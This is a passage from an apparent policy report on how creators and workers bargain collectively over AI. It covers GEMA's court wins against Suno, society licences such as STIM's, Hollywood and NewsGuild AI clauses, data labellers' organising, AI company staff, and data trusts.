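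The same court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026. The case concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, GEMA made its case by giving Suno's system prompts that contained a song's title, lyrics and a style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered the same prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song, and some of the results recognisably reproduced the original music.

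Suno argued that its model holds only learned patterns, and that GEMA had steered it with narrow prompts. Picking the closest of 176 attempts makes a match more likely, so this objection deserves some weight. But the court found the matches too long and complex to be chance, and noted that repeating a prompt doesn't specify the tune. Morrison Foerster expects this finding to be a focus of any appeal.

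The court divided training into two phases. Copying songs into a machine-readable form so that software can analyse them falls under the mining exception. Keeping them in the finished model does not, because by then the copying no longer serves analysis. Suno also failed on a separate ground, because it had taken the recordings from YouTube by getting round a technical protection measure and so lacked the lawful access that the exception requires.

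A German court would not normally rule on copying in the United States, where Suno had trained its models, but the Munich court did so using the power Welp had described to combine claims in one court. The judges applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence, largely because the model could produce songs substantially similar to the originals. They spent 30 pages explaining fair use to German readers, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), which also points out that the ruling contradicts a British court's view of whether a trained model contains copies. American judges don't have to follow the Munich ruling.

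Under the ruling, Suno must stop reproducing the six works, including for training, and tell GEMA how extensively it used them and what it earned. It must also pay damages, which the court has yet to set. Complete Music Update, a trade publication, thinks Suno must in practice stop using GEMA's entire repertoire unless it gets a licence, because the same reasoning would apply to any GEMA song in its training data. GEMA had chosen only six works to keep the evidence manageable. The ruling was not final, and in September 2026 Suno was considering an appeal.

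Damages for six songs are probably too small to matter to a company that investors valued at $5.4 billion in June 2026. German law has no equivalent of American statutory damages, and its courts often award the licence fee that a reasonable user would have paid. GEMA's published tariff is therefore useful even before anyone accepts it, because a court can use it as a starting point. However, a tariff that no comparable company has accepted is fairly weak evidence of a market price.

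A bigger weakness is that GEMA won both cases by extracting its members' songs from the models. A developer that trained its model to memorise very little, and had lawful access to the music, would be harder to beat. GEMA would then need its other argument, that the opt-out makes unlicensed training illegal whether or not the model memorises anything. The opt-out isn't among the grounds that Morrison Foerster reports for denying Suno the exception. In his March talk, GEMA's Welp argued that the law must treat a central declaration by representative rights holders as sufficient, which suggests that the point isn't settled.

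The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of this in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. However, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court in November that the questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His advice doesn't bind the court, but if the judges follow it, the German appeal courts may have to decide GEMA's cases without an answer from the Court of Justice.

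### Who has taken a licence

No large AI developer is publicly known to have taken GEMA's licence. In its account of its lawsuits, GEMA concedes that the licence "is not yet established on the market" and says many providers are using the legal uncertainty to put off paying.

GEMA has had more success with a narrower product. Shortly before the Suno ruling, it launched PLAI, a dataset of around 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres, which it sells with the rights to train on them. The first customer was Klangio, a German company whose software turns recordings into sheet music. GEMA offers PLAI to makers of tools that assist musicians and whose output does not compete with the works in the dataset. So the sale shows that a small developer will pay for clean, licensed data, but it is weak evidence about whether Suno would pay 30 per cent of its income.

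By September 2026 Suno had licensing agreements with other music companies, namely Warner Music Group, BMG and the distributor Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Its rival Udio settled with Universal and Warner and reached deals with the independent labels' licensing body Merlin and the publisher Kobalt. A third AI music company, KLAY, signed deals with all three major music groups. In June 2026 the American music publishers' trade association announced industry-wide agreements with Udio and KLAY, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers strike AI licensing deals with Udio and KLAY*.

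These companies had good reasons to start with the big music groups. A major can license recordings and many of the songs on them, while GEMA can license only the songs. Universal, Sony and Warner had also sued Suno and Udio in the United States, where damages can be far larger. Complete Music Update explains that publishers probably control the relevant rights for British and American songs, while societies control them across much of the rest of Europe. A developer could therefore license much popular music without dealing with GEMA, but it would still lack some rights in Germany.

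Other societies are trying to make that gap more expensive by suing. Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025, and SOCAN sued it in Canada's Federal Court in September 2026. SOCAN's suit challenges Suno's output and its streaming to Canadian users, but not the copying involved in training. SOCAN therefore doesn't have to argue about whether Canadian law applies to training that took place abroad, but its suit doesn't help songwriters whose music the model was trained on and doesn't recognisably reproduce.

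### Licensing for people who never joined

GEMA brought its members into AI licensing through an assembly vote, whereas STIM asked its members individually. STIM's AI licence, launched in September 2025, covers only works whose creators have explicitly agreed to take part (RouteNote, 2025). The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs. Licensees pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, and they must use outside software to estimate which human works influenced each output.

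STIM's approach started as a pilot with two start-ups, Songfox and the attribution company Sureel. It gives the clearest evidence of consent, but it offers developers less because the catalogue contains only the works of people who agreed to take part. A partial catalogue may be enough for a small developer that wants a lawful source of music, but probably not for a large one that wants to settle its liability for everything it has already copied.

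An extended collective licence fills gaps in a collecting society's coverage by including rights owners who never joined. EU law allows member states to provide for such licences if the society is sufficiently representative, treats non-members equally, publicises the licence, and lets owners opt out easily at any time. The Nordic countries have used them for decades, including for broadcasting and photocopying.

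Denmark's system shows how extended licensing would fit with the mining exception. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the country's general extended licence can cover uses that the exception doesn't permit. Many Danish owners have taken their work outside the exception by reserving their rights, often because Koda or the publishers' association recommended it. If an owner outside the society has reserved nothing, a developer with lawful access can mine her work for free, and the licence brings her no money for it. If she has reserved her rights because she wants no AI company to use her work, an extended licence could still let companies license it unless she also opts out of that licence.

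Some creators object strongly to anyone licensing their work to AI companies by default. Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree on extended licences for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew it within about two months, following protests from artists and writers. Extended licensing still has support among the societies and their advisers. Welp called for it in his talk, partly to get around the lack of transparency about training data, and an expert group reporting to the Danish Ministry of Culture recommended improving the conditions for collective AI licences. Extended licensing may also raise problems under competition law, because a society that already dominates its market would also represent people who aren't its members. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) examines this problem.

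In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not opt out. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they commercialised their systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single new body would collect the money and pass it to owners through existing collecting societies. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining, with an opt-out for owners. The proposal came out as a working paper for public comment, and it needs an amendment to India's Copyright Act to take effect.

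India's scheme is a pure liability rule. No developer could refuse to pay by citing unresolved law, as GEMA says many do now, and little-known authors would be entitled to money without organising. But copyright owners could not withhold their works, so their income would depend on how hard the collecting body and the technology companies each argued before the rate-setting committee.

Europe is considering something similar. The French developer Mistral called for a European levy in 2026, and in November the think tank Open Future published a detailed design for collective remuneration. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the content that models train on, because licences go to the largest rights holders. The music deals so far have mostly followed that pattern. A developer might ask for a levy because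 a predictable charge that its competitors also pay may be cheaper than years of lawsuits.

### Charging for uses that are already free

Viveca Still, a Finnish government legal adviser, argues in *Licensing works for AI* (2026) that the Nordic collecting societies ask for too much. She accepts that it is uncertain how far the mining exceptions cover generative AI, and that a company plainly needs permission to put protected content in its output. But she finds it equally obvious that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers. She says the societies extend their licences to such uses, and questions whether this is compatible with their duties under Directive 2014/26.

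Suppose a company pays for a database of articles and wants to run software over them to find trends. The mining exception allows this if the publishers have not reserved their rights. If the only licence on offer bundles this analysis with the right to reproduce passages in a chatbot's answers, the company pays for something it could do for free. A competitive seller would lose customers by bundling the two, but a collecting society has no close competitor. *Apply AI?* (Wyber, 2026), written on behalf of Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for libraries and researchers, similarly objects that organisations may face another licence, another payment or a contractual ban when they use AI on material they can already lawfully access.

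Among the societies, the Nordic music societies came closest to answering this in April 2025, before Still's article, when they took the position that developing and commercialising any AI model, system or service involves acts that need a licence. STIM's version of the statement lists data collection among these acts, and also text and data mining "if and to the extent it applies". Koda's *Nordic music organisations* adds that if a company won't disclose what it trained on, the law should presume that it used protected music. The position is a claim about what the law requires, and it doesn't explain how a society should price a licence when part of the use is free.

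The societies' better argument is that many Nordic owners have reserved their rights, and where the reservation is valid, a commercial company does need a licence for mining. Still's objection is strongest for scientific research, where a reservation has no effect, and for works whose owners reserved nothing. The Munich court divided training into a permitted phase and a forbidden one, which also gives her some support, since it implies that a tariff for "training" may include steps that need no licence. The simplest remedy would be to price the uses separately. A customer could then decline any that it thinks need no licence, and if the society disagreed, a tribunal could decide.

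### How to divide the money

A music generator can't list the songs that shaped its output the way a radio station can list the songs it played, because training spreads each song's influence across the whole model. The society therefore has to divide the money by some substitute measure, and its choice greatly affects how much each rightsholder receives.

A collecting society might have €100,000 to divide among 1,000 songs, of which 100 are hits that account for 90 per cent of streaming plays. If the society pays according to plays, each hit earns €900 and each of the other songs about €11. If it pays the same for every song in the training set, each earns €100. If it pays according to attribution software that traces half of the generator's output to the hits, each hit earns €500 and each of the other songs about €56.

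Paying by plays costs little because the society already has the figures. But it assumes that songs more popular with listeners are also more useful to a model, which is doubtful. A model might learn more from an obscure recording of an unusual instrument than from the hundredth pop song in the same style. Equal payment per song avoids that assumption, but it rewards people for registering as many songs as they can, which is a bigger problem now that AI makes songs quickly. GEMA received 3 million new registrations in 2025, and Welp explained that it credits each work entirely to human authors, even if AI generated part of it. Under an equal split, someone could use a music generator to write hundreds of songs and collect a share of what the generator's owner pays, if the songs were included in a later training set.

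STIM requires its licensees to use attribution software called Sureel. *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, says that Sureel can trace each output to the works that influenced it and make revenues auditable in real time. An audit can confirm that the money was divided according to Sureel's estimates, but it is harder to check whether those estimates are right, because researchers are far from solving attribution.

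Better attribution could also change what a society may charge. In *Kanal 5 v STIM* (2008), two Swedish television channels complained that STIM was abusing its dominant position by taking a percentage of their revenue. The EU's Court of Justice allowed such a charge if it was broadly proportionate to the amount of music broadcast, unless a more precise method existed that would not raise costs disproportionately. If software like Sureel's works, a developer could cite the case against a flat 30 per cent and ask to pay only for the influence the software detects.

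The money then goes to whoever holds the rights in each song, who may be a publisher rather than the songwriter. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports this problem for AI licences generally. The payments may also be small. If the €6.12 million from the earlier example were divided among all of the roughly 2.1 million owners that GEMA represents, they would receive an average of €2.91 each, so a society can't spend much on working out how much each owner deserves.

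## Unions

A collecting society can sell only the rights its members own, and many people whose work is used to train AI own none. A Hollywood screenwriter, for example, usually gives the studio the copyright in her script as a condition of the job, so she cannot refuse to license it for AI training. She can still refuse to write the next script, and a union can organise writers to refuse together.

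### From signature cards to arbitration

American union drives usually start with workers signing cards to show their support. When at least 30 per cent of a proposed bargaining unit (a group of workers with similar jobs and interests) have signed, the union can ask the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, to hold a secret ballot. The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast. An employer can also recognise a union without a ballot if most of the unit supports it.

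The winning union becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit. If 60 people vote in a unit of 100, 31 votes are enough to bind all 100. The employer can no longer make separate deals that undercut the union's. In return, the union owes a duty of fair representation to the workers who didn't choose it.

The employer must then bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. It doesn't have to agree to anything, and after a genuine deadlock it can impose its final offer. It can refuse to discuss other subjects, and the union may not strike to make it discuss them.

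An employer's duty to bargain over AI depends on how it plans to use the technology. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court let a company close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, though the company still had to bargain over the effects on staff. Replacing people with software that does the same work looks more like *Fibreboard*. An employer could probably refuse to bargain over how its chatbot treats the public, because that is further from working conditions.

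If talks fail, the workers can strike. American employers can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions, so the threat of a strike works best when replacements are hard to find. AI could weaken that threat, because a studio that can finish a film with digital copies of its actors has much less to fear from an actors' strike.

Once members ratify it, a union contract normally bans strikes while it is in force and sends disputes to arbitration. The union files a grievance, and if management doesn't settle it, a private arbitrator hears the evidence and issues a ruling that courts rarely overturn. This makes an AI clause much easier to enforce than a company's published principles. But the protection can end when the contract does. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told members in 2023 that it couldn't arbitrate claims that arose after its 2020 film and television contracts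 ended, unless the producers separately agreed to it.

### Industry agreements and works councils

Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and most American unions negotiate with one employer at a time. In much of Europe, a union and an employers' association negotiate for a whole industry, and some governments extend the agreement to companies that didn't sign it. Employers that accept limits on AI then have less reason to fear that competitors will undercut them. But an agreement covering thousands of companies can set only general standards. Spain's 2021 agreement for banks, for instance, lets staff ask for a person to intervene in fully automated decisions, but somebody still has to apply that rule to each system in each bank.

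In Germany, bargaining over AI at work is often done by a works council, which all the staff elect, whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. A system that logs how quickly each employee answers customers would need the council's agreement even if the company bought it only to write the answers.

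If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints half of its members, and a neutral chair can break a tie. A German employer therefore can't impose its final offer on monitoring after a deadlock, whereas an American employer can. The council can't block a system indefinitely, though, because the board may approve it with conditions. The council also can't call a strike, because German law leaves strikes to unions.

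The right also depends on what the employer itself can see. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT at work. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they typed, and it couldn't use any records OpenAI kept to monitor staff.

Some councils have agreed on much fuller rules. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes an agreement covering a group of companies that sorts AI tools by their transparency and the workers they affect. The agreement also creates an AI ethics board to oversee compliance.

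Spain and the European Union have tried to give worker representatives better information. Marciniak points to Spain's 2021 Riders Law, which entitles representatives to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that influence working conditions. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds rights to information, consultation and human review for people who work through apps such as Uber. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into law.

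The European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many unions lack the expertise to negotiate over algorithms. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work*, a researcher who surveyed unions in 2023 recalls that they didn't understand how the technologies worked, "let alone how to negotiate around them". German law partly deals with this by presuming that a works council needs an outside expert, paid for by the employer, when it has to assess AI.

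Union agreements on AI were still fairly unusual in Europe when researchers last counted them. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that 20 per cent of service-sector unions had an agreement that addressed AI and 42 per cent were discussing or negotiating the subject. The sample was 148 union representatives in 32 countries, according to UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* (2024).

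The survey dates from 2023, so its figures are old. Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which worked on the project with UNI Europa, also says the survey is not representative, and puts the share of unions without an AI agreement at 62 per cent. Unions with no interest in AI may have been less likely to reply, which would make even the 20 per cent figure for unions with an agreement too high. An agreement with one vague sentence on AI also counts the same as one with binding rules.

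### What the screenwriters won

The most detailed AI clauses come from Hollywood, where the major studios bargain jointly with unions through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days over pay, streaming and AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The guild had first proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The AMPTP rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*.

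The writers won much more than meetings, but not a ban on AI. Under the terms listed in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, studios can't require a writer to use a tool such as ChatGPT, and she needs the studio's consent to use one. Studios must tell her if material they give her came from AI. Text that AI produces doesn't count as literary material, so if a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, the contract treats her as the first writer and the studio can't pay her only the lower fee for a rewrite.

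This removes one financial reason to start with a machine's draft, but the contract doesn't stop a studio from using AI or require a payment when it does. The guild won nothing definite on training in 2023 and only reserved its right to argue that using writers' scripts to train AI breaks the contract or the law.

In 2026 the WGA and the studios reached a deal after about three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. The deal keeps the earlier protections and adds a clause on training. Under this clause, a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train a generative AI system, and the guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026).

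The clause applies only when the studio licenses the scripts to an unaffiliated company for compensation and the AI system is publicly and commercially available. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts doesn't have to give notice under this clause. A studio that licenses its scripts can notify the guild afterwards, since the clause sets no deadline for the notice and gives the guild no power to refuse. If a studio sold a training licence for $50 million, the contract wouldn't entitle the writers to any particular share of the money.

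Training was also probably not the writers' main concern. The WGA's summary describes the union's health fund as a key focus of the talks, and estimates that the companies will put an extra $280 million into it over the contract's term. A union has one strike threat to back all its demands, so members with expensive health insurance may reasonably prefer to use it to secure health funding. The contract runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual, and the guild will have few chances to improve the training clause before then.

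### Copies of actors and invented actors

SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023. Its contract required consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. If a studio hired an actor for a film and used her replica in it, the studio had to pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked.

The actors' 2026 contract closes several gaps in those rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning anyone, so the contract makes clear that the same protections apply. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio will need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language. A studio that uses a replica it didn't make, such as one the actor already owns, must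 pay at least the minimum daily rate. It must also pay residuals, the fees for reusing a performance, if a live actor would have earned them.

Another clause bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use would need her consent and she could have refused to do the work in person. Without this rule, studios could use replicas of striking actors to help break the strike.

The contract is weaker on what it calls "synthetics", AI-generated characters that pass for human actors but don't resemble anyone in particular. When a studio uses one in place of an actor, there is nobody to ask for consent. Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that studios using a synthetic pay the equivalent of an actor's wage into a compensation fund. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to studio sources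 cited in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the AMPTP would not consider it.

The studios declared that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain, and if they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but according to RedShark News, the union's leaders argue that this test and the arbitration clause will together limit synthetic performers to a small number of edge cases.

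A simple example shows how much depends on the arbitrator. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 for a role and a synthetic would cost $5,000. A Tilly Tax would raise the cost of the synthetic to $55,000, and the studio would no longer save money by using it. Under the actual contract, the studio's expected cost is

5,000 + p × D

where p is the chance that it loses in arbitration and D is the damages. If p is one half and D is the actor's lost $50,000, the synthetic costs $30,000 on average and is still the cheaper choice. D would have to exceed $90,000 before the studio did better by hiring the actor. The contract says damages won't necessarily be limited to the actor's pay, so an arbitrator could award that much, but no studio or actor can know in advance. The process also takes about a month, by the union's estimate, and on a tight shooting schedule the delay may deter a studio more than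 the damages.

The actors accepted nearly the same clause on training as the writers, which provides for notice and a meeting but no guaranteed payment. Members ratified the contract with 91.4 per cent in favour, according to Screen Daily. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports a turnout of 19.3 per cent, which means about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for the contract.

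### Video games and the limits of consent

SAG-AFTRA's video game contract followed a separate strike that began in July 2024 and lasted nearly a year. A member of the union's negotiating committee told Reuters, in a story that TRT World carried, that AI was "the centerpiece of our proposal package". Members approved the contract in July 2025 by 95 to 5 per cent, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*.

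An employer needs an actor's written consent for a replica and must give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the copy. For most uses in future games, it can't get that consent when it first hires the actor, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Actors earn a fee for each line that a copy of their voice speaks, and a line is roughly ten words. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay. Actors can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

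According to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), these rules cover a replica only if it is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, and the contract doesn't clearly define that phrase. A company that blended fifty actors' voices into one that nobody recognised might owe them nothing. Neither law firm describes any restriction on training.

Consent also gives the actor whom a company copies more protection than it gives other actors. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's estate had agreed to this, but its consent did not protect other actors who could have voiced the character. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board against a subsidiary of the game's owner, Epic Games, alleging that the subsidiary had replaced human voice work without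 giving the union notice or a chance to bargain.

### The newsroom that switched off two AI tools

American journalists have tested an AI clause in arbitration. About 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News belong to a unit of the NewsGuild, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). According to the CWA, their contract required human oversight of AI tools' work and 60 days' notice of new tools so that the union could bargain over them.

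Politico launched two AI products without following these rules. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other built reports for paying subscribers. The union filed grievances in August 2024. In November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with both products, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The arbitrator wrote that if the goal was speed at the expense of accuracy, "AI is the clear winner", as quoted in Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down both tools, according to the union's *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

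This is unusually strong evidence that a union clause can change what an AI system does in public. Readers who had never heard of the contract stopped receiving summaries that no journalist had checked. But the shutdown came 21 months after the union's first grievance, long after the convention and the debate. The two clauses require notice and oversight, so they don't prevent Politico from introducing a similar tool if it follows the procedure.

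The two clauses in the Politico arbitration do not apply to the developers that train on journalism. They have no bearing, for example, on the 2023 deal in which Politico's owner, Axel Springer, licensed articles from its publications to OpenAI.

### Why the clauses rarely reach the developer

Hollywood's unions bargain with studios, and the NewsGuild bargains with publishers. These employers mostly use AI that other companies built, so a clause in a union contract can influence the model itself only if the employer passes the demand on to the developer when it buys the product.

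Employers often have little power over AI developers. Suppose that all the studios, game companies and newsrooms with union AI clauses spend $20 million a year with a developer whose annual revenue is $40 billion. If they all left, the developer would lose 0.05 per cent of its revenue. It might add a setting they requested, such as a log of who approved each output, but it would be very unlikely to retrain a model for them. Marciniak notes that dependence on proprietary systems can also limit what employers and worker representatives are able to inspect. An employer can't tell a union what data a model was trained on if the developer won't disclose it.

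The studios own the copyright in the films, which gives them a source of leverage that their unions lack. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studio companies, asking them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. Henerson (2026) reports in the guild's magazine that it was still urging them to "come off the sidelines" in September 2026. In October 2026 the WGA, SAG-AFTRA and others also filed briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

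A few agreements bind developers directly. SAG-AFTRA signed one with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, in January 2024, covering digital copies of actors' voices for video games. It later signed another with Ethovox, which planned to build a voice model from actors' recordings and pay the actors session fees and a share of the revenue. Both companies needed actors to record new material, so they had much more reason to sign than a developer that can scrape existing recordings.

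Microsoft develops AI and also employs union members at its video game studios. Its agreement with ZeniMax game testers, represented by the CWA, requires notice when AI may affect their work and lets the union bargain over the impact. But the testers bargain over AI in their own workplace, and other users of Microsoft's products have no part in those negotiations. Developers also fund union-run training programmes, but this funding doesn't give unions any bargaining rights.

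Unions can sometimes do more about AI through an ordinary pay claim than through an AI clause. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour with an AI assistant. An employer with a fixed number of issues to resolve could then use about 13 per cent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87), or keep everyone and either shorten the working week or raise pay. A union can bargain over that choice without knowing how the developer trained the model.

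### Data labellers and content moderators

AI developers rely on data labellers and on the content moderators who remove violent or illegal material from platforms and training data. If these workers all stopped work, developers would notice quickly. But most of them work for contractors, and a developer can often switch to another contractor.

Suppose a developer buys a million hours of labelling a year at $10 an hour, and moving to another contractor would cost it $1.5 million. If the workers win an extra $2 an hour and the contractor passes it on, the developer pays $2 million more and can save $500,000 in the first year by leaving. The workers can therefore safely win at most an extra $1.50 an hour in that year. They can win more if the work needs rare skills, or if labellers at competing contractors organise too.

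People who rated search results for Google through the contractor RaterLabs campaigned for higher pay with the Alphabet Workers Union, and in January 2023 their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. A year later Google ended its contract with RaterLabs' parent company, Appen, which had earned about 30 per cent of its revenue from Google. There is no good evidence that the pay campaign caused this, but it shows how vulnerable such workers are to the loss of a contract, even after they win a raise.

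American law sometimes treats a company that hires a contractor as a joint employer of the contractor's workers, and the company must then bargain alongside the contractor. In 2023 YouTube Music workers employed in Texas by the contractor Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionize, and the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was their joint employer. Google refused to bargain and challenged the ruling. Its contract with Cognizant ended before the courts settled the dispute, so the workers never got to bargain.

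Kenyan workers have also had to fight over who their employer is. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Others were already suing Meta and its contractor Sama over mass redundancies and working conditions. Meta argued that it didn't employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta there.

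That ruling removed an important defence, but it didn't give the moderators a contract or compensation. The Data Labelers Association, a separate Kenyan group, campaigns for better pay and gives workers a place to compare experiences. No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a collective agreement with either organisation. Without one, the workers have no arbitrator and must rely on lawsuits, publicity and whatever their contractors will concede.

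Workers can organise more easily when a company employs them directly, but the company can still replace them. In July 2025 TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike with the German union ver.di after the company announced plans to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. They mainly demanded longer notice and severance pay, because TikTok had already decided it could do without them. TikTok refused to negotiate with the union. In August it told hundreds of moderators in London that their jobs were at risk, about a week before they were due to vote on union recognition. TikTok said it was reorganising its moderation work.

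### Staff of the AI companies

The engineers and researchers who build models are much harder to replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees jointly threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The employees had no union, but the board reinstated Altman within days.

Their demand was about who ran the company, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on who did. Google's staff have used similar pressure to change how their employer's AI is used. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The promise was only a published policy. If it had been in a union contract,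 the staff could have appealed to an arbitrator, at least until the contract expired.

Google has a union in the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union, but it represents a small minority of staff and has never won a company-wide ballot. The union can campaign and support members with complaints, but Google has no duty to bargain with it on behalf of most employees. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 London employees of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had abandoned its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

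Union recognition might not get AI company staff what they want. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the union can apply for compulsory recognition, but this covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. An American employer could likewise argue that military contracts and the safety of its models are business decisions that it doesn't have to bargain over. The law doesn't oblige employers to discuss behaviour terms, but staff could still ask for them and might well succeed, because their employers badly need them and would struggle to replace them.

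In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the United States government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A demand to a single employer would have been a poor substitute, because a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to the others. The letter brought together staff from competing companies, as an industry-wide union would.

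But the signatories spoke only for themselves, and nobody has a legal duty to bargain with them. They may also have little protection if an employer objects. American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and the Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this can include political appeals if they concern the employees' interests as employees. A letter about automating AI research could qualify, since it is partly about the signatories' own jobs, but a letter only about the danger to everyone else would be harder to defend.

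## Data trusts and data cooperatives

People who only chat with an AI system usually have no catalogue of work to license through a collecting society and no job to strike from, but they often have legal rights over data about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it let people see what data an organisation holds on them, take a copy elsewhere, object to some uses and sometimes have the data deleted. Few people use these rights, and a single deletion request has almost no effect on a company. Data trusts and data cooperatives pool the rights of many people so that a collective refusal might affect the company more.

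### How a trust would hold data rights

In an ordinary trust, a settlor hands property to trustees, who look after it for beneficiaries. For example, a grandmother might put a house in trust for her grandchildren. The trustees control the house, but they may not sell it cheaply to a friend, and the grandchildren can sue them if they do.

Delacroix and Lawrence's *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) applies the legal trust to personal data. Members would be both the settlors, who place their legal rights over their data in the trust, and the beneficiaries. The trustees could then act for all members at once by demanding copies of their data from a company, objecting to a use, or negotiating terms. They would owe the members undivided loyalty, so a trustee who took a commission from a developer, or who also ran a business that bought the data, would be in breach.

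Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different terms. One might share nearly everything with medical researchers, and another might refuse all commercial use. People could choose between them and switch. To leave, a member would withdraw the trustees' authority and have them ask licensees to delete her data, though this would not undo its effect on models already trained on it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a data trust is legally a trust. A trust normally needs property, and English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that ownership doesn't matter, because the trust holds whatever rights data protection law grants. The trust is then only as strong as those rights. An American in a state without a privacy statute would have few rights to place in one. A European member can't permanently give up her GDPR rights, so she could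 still consent to a use that her trustees had refused.

The idea also fits some training data badly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) focuses on personal data and largely leaves other kinds for future work, but much of the data developers want, such as novels and software, isn't mainly personal.

### Cooperatives, data unions and brokers

Suppose a developer offers a data trust £100,000 for a year of sleep records from 10,000 people. The trustees would decide under the trust's terms, and they would have to refuse if those terms ruled out commercial use, even if most members wanted their £10 share.

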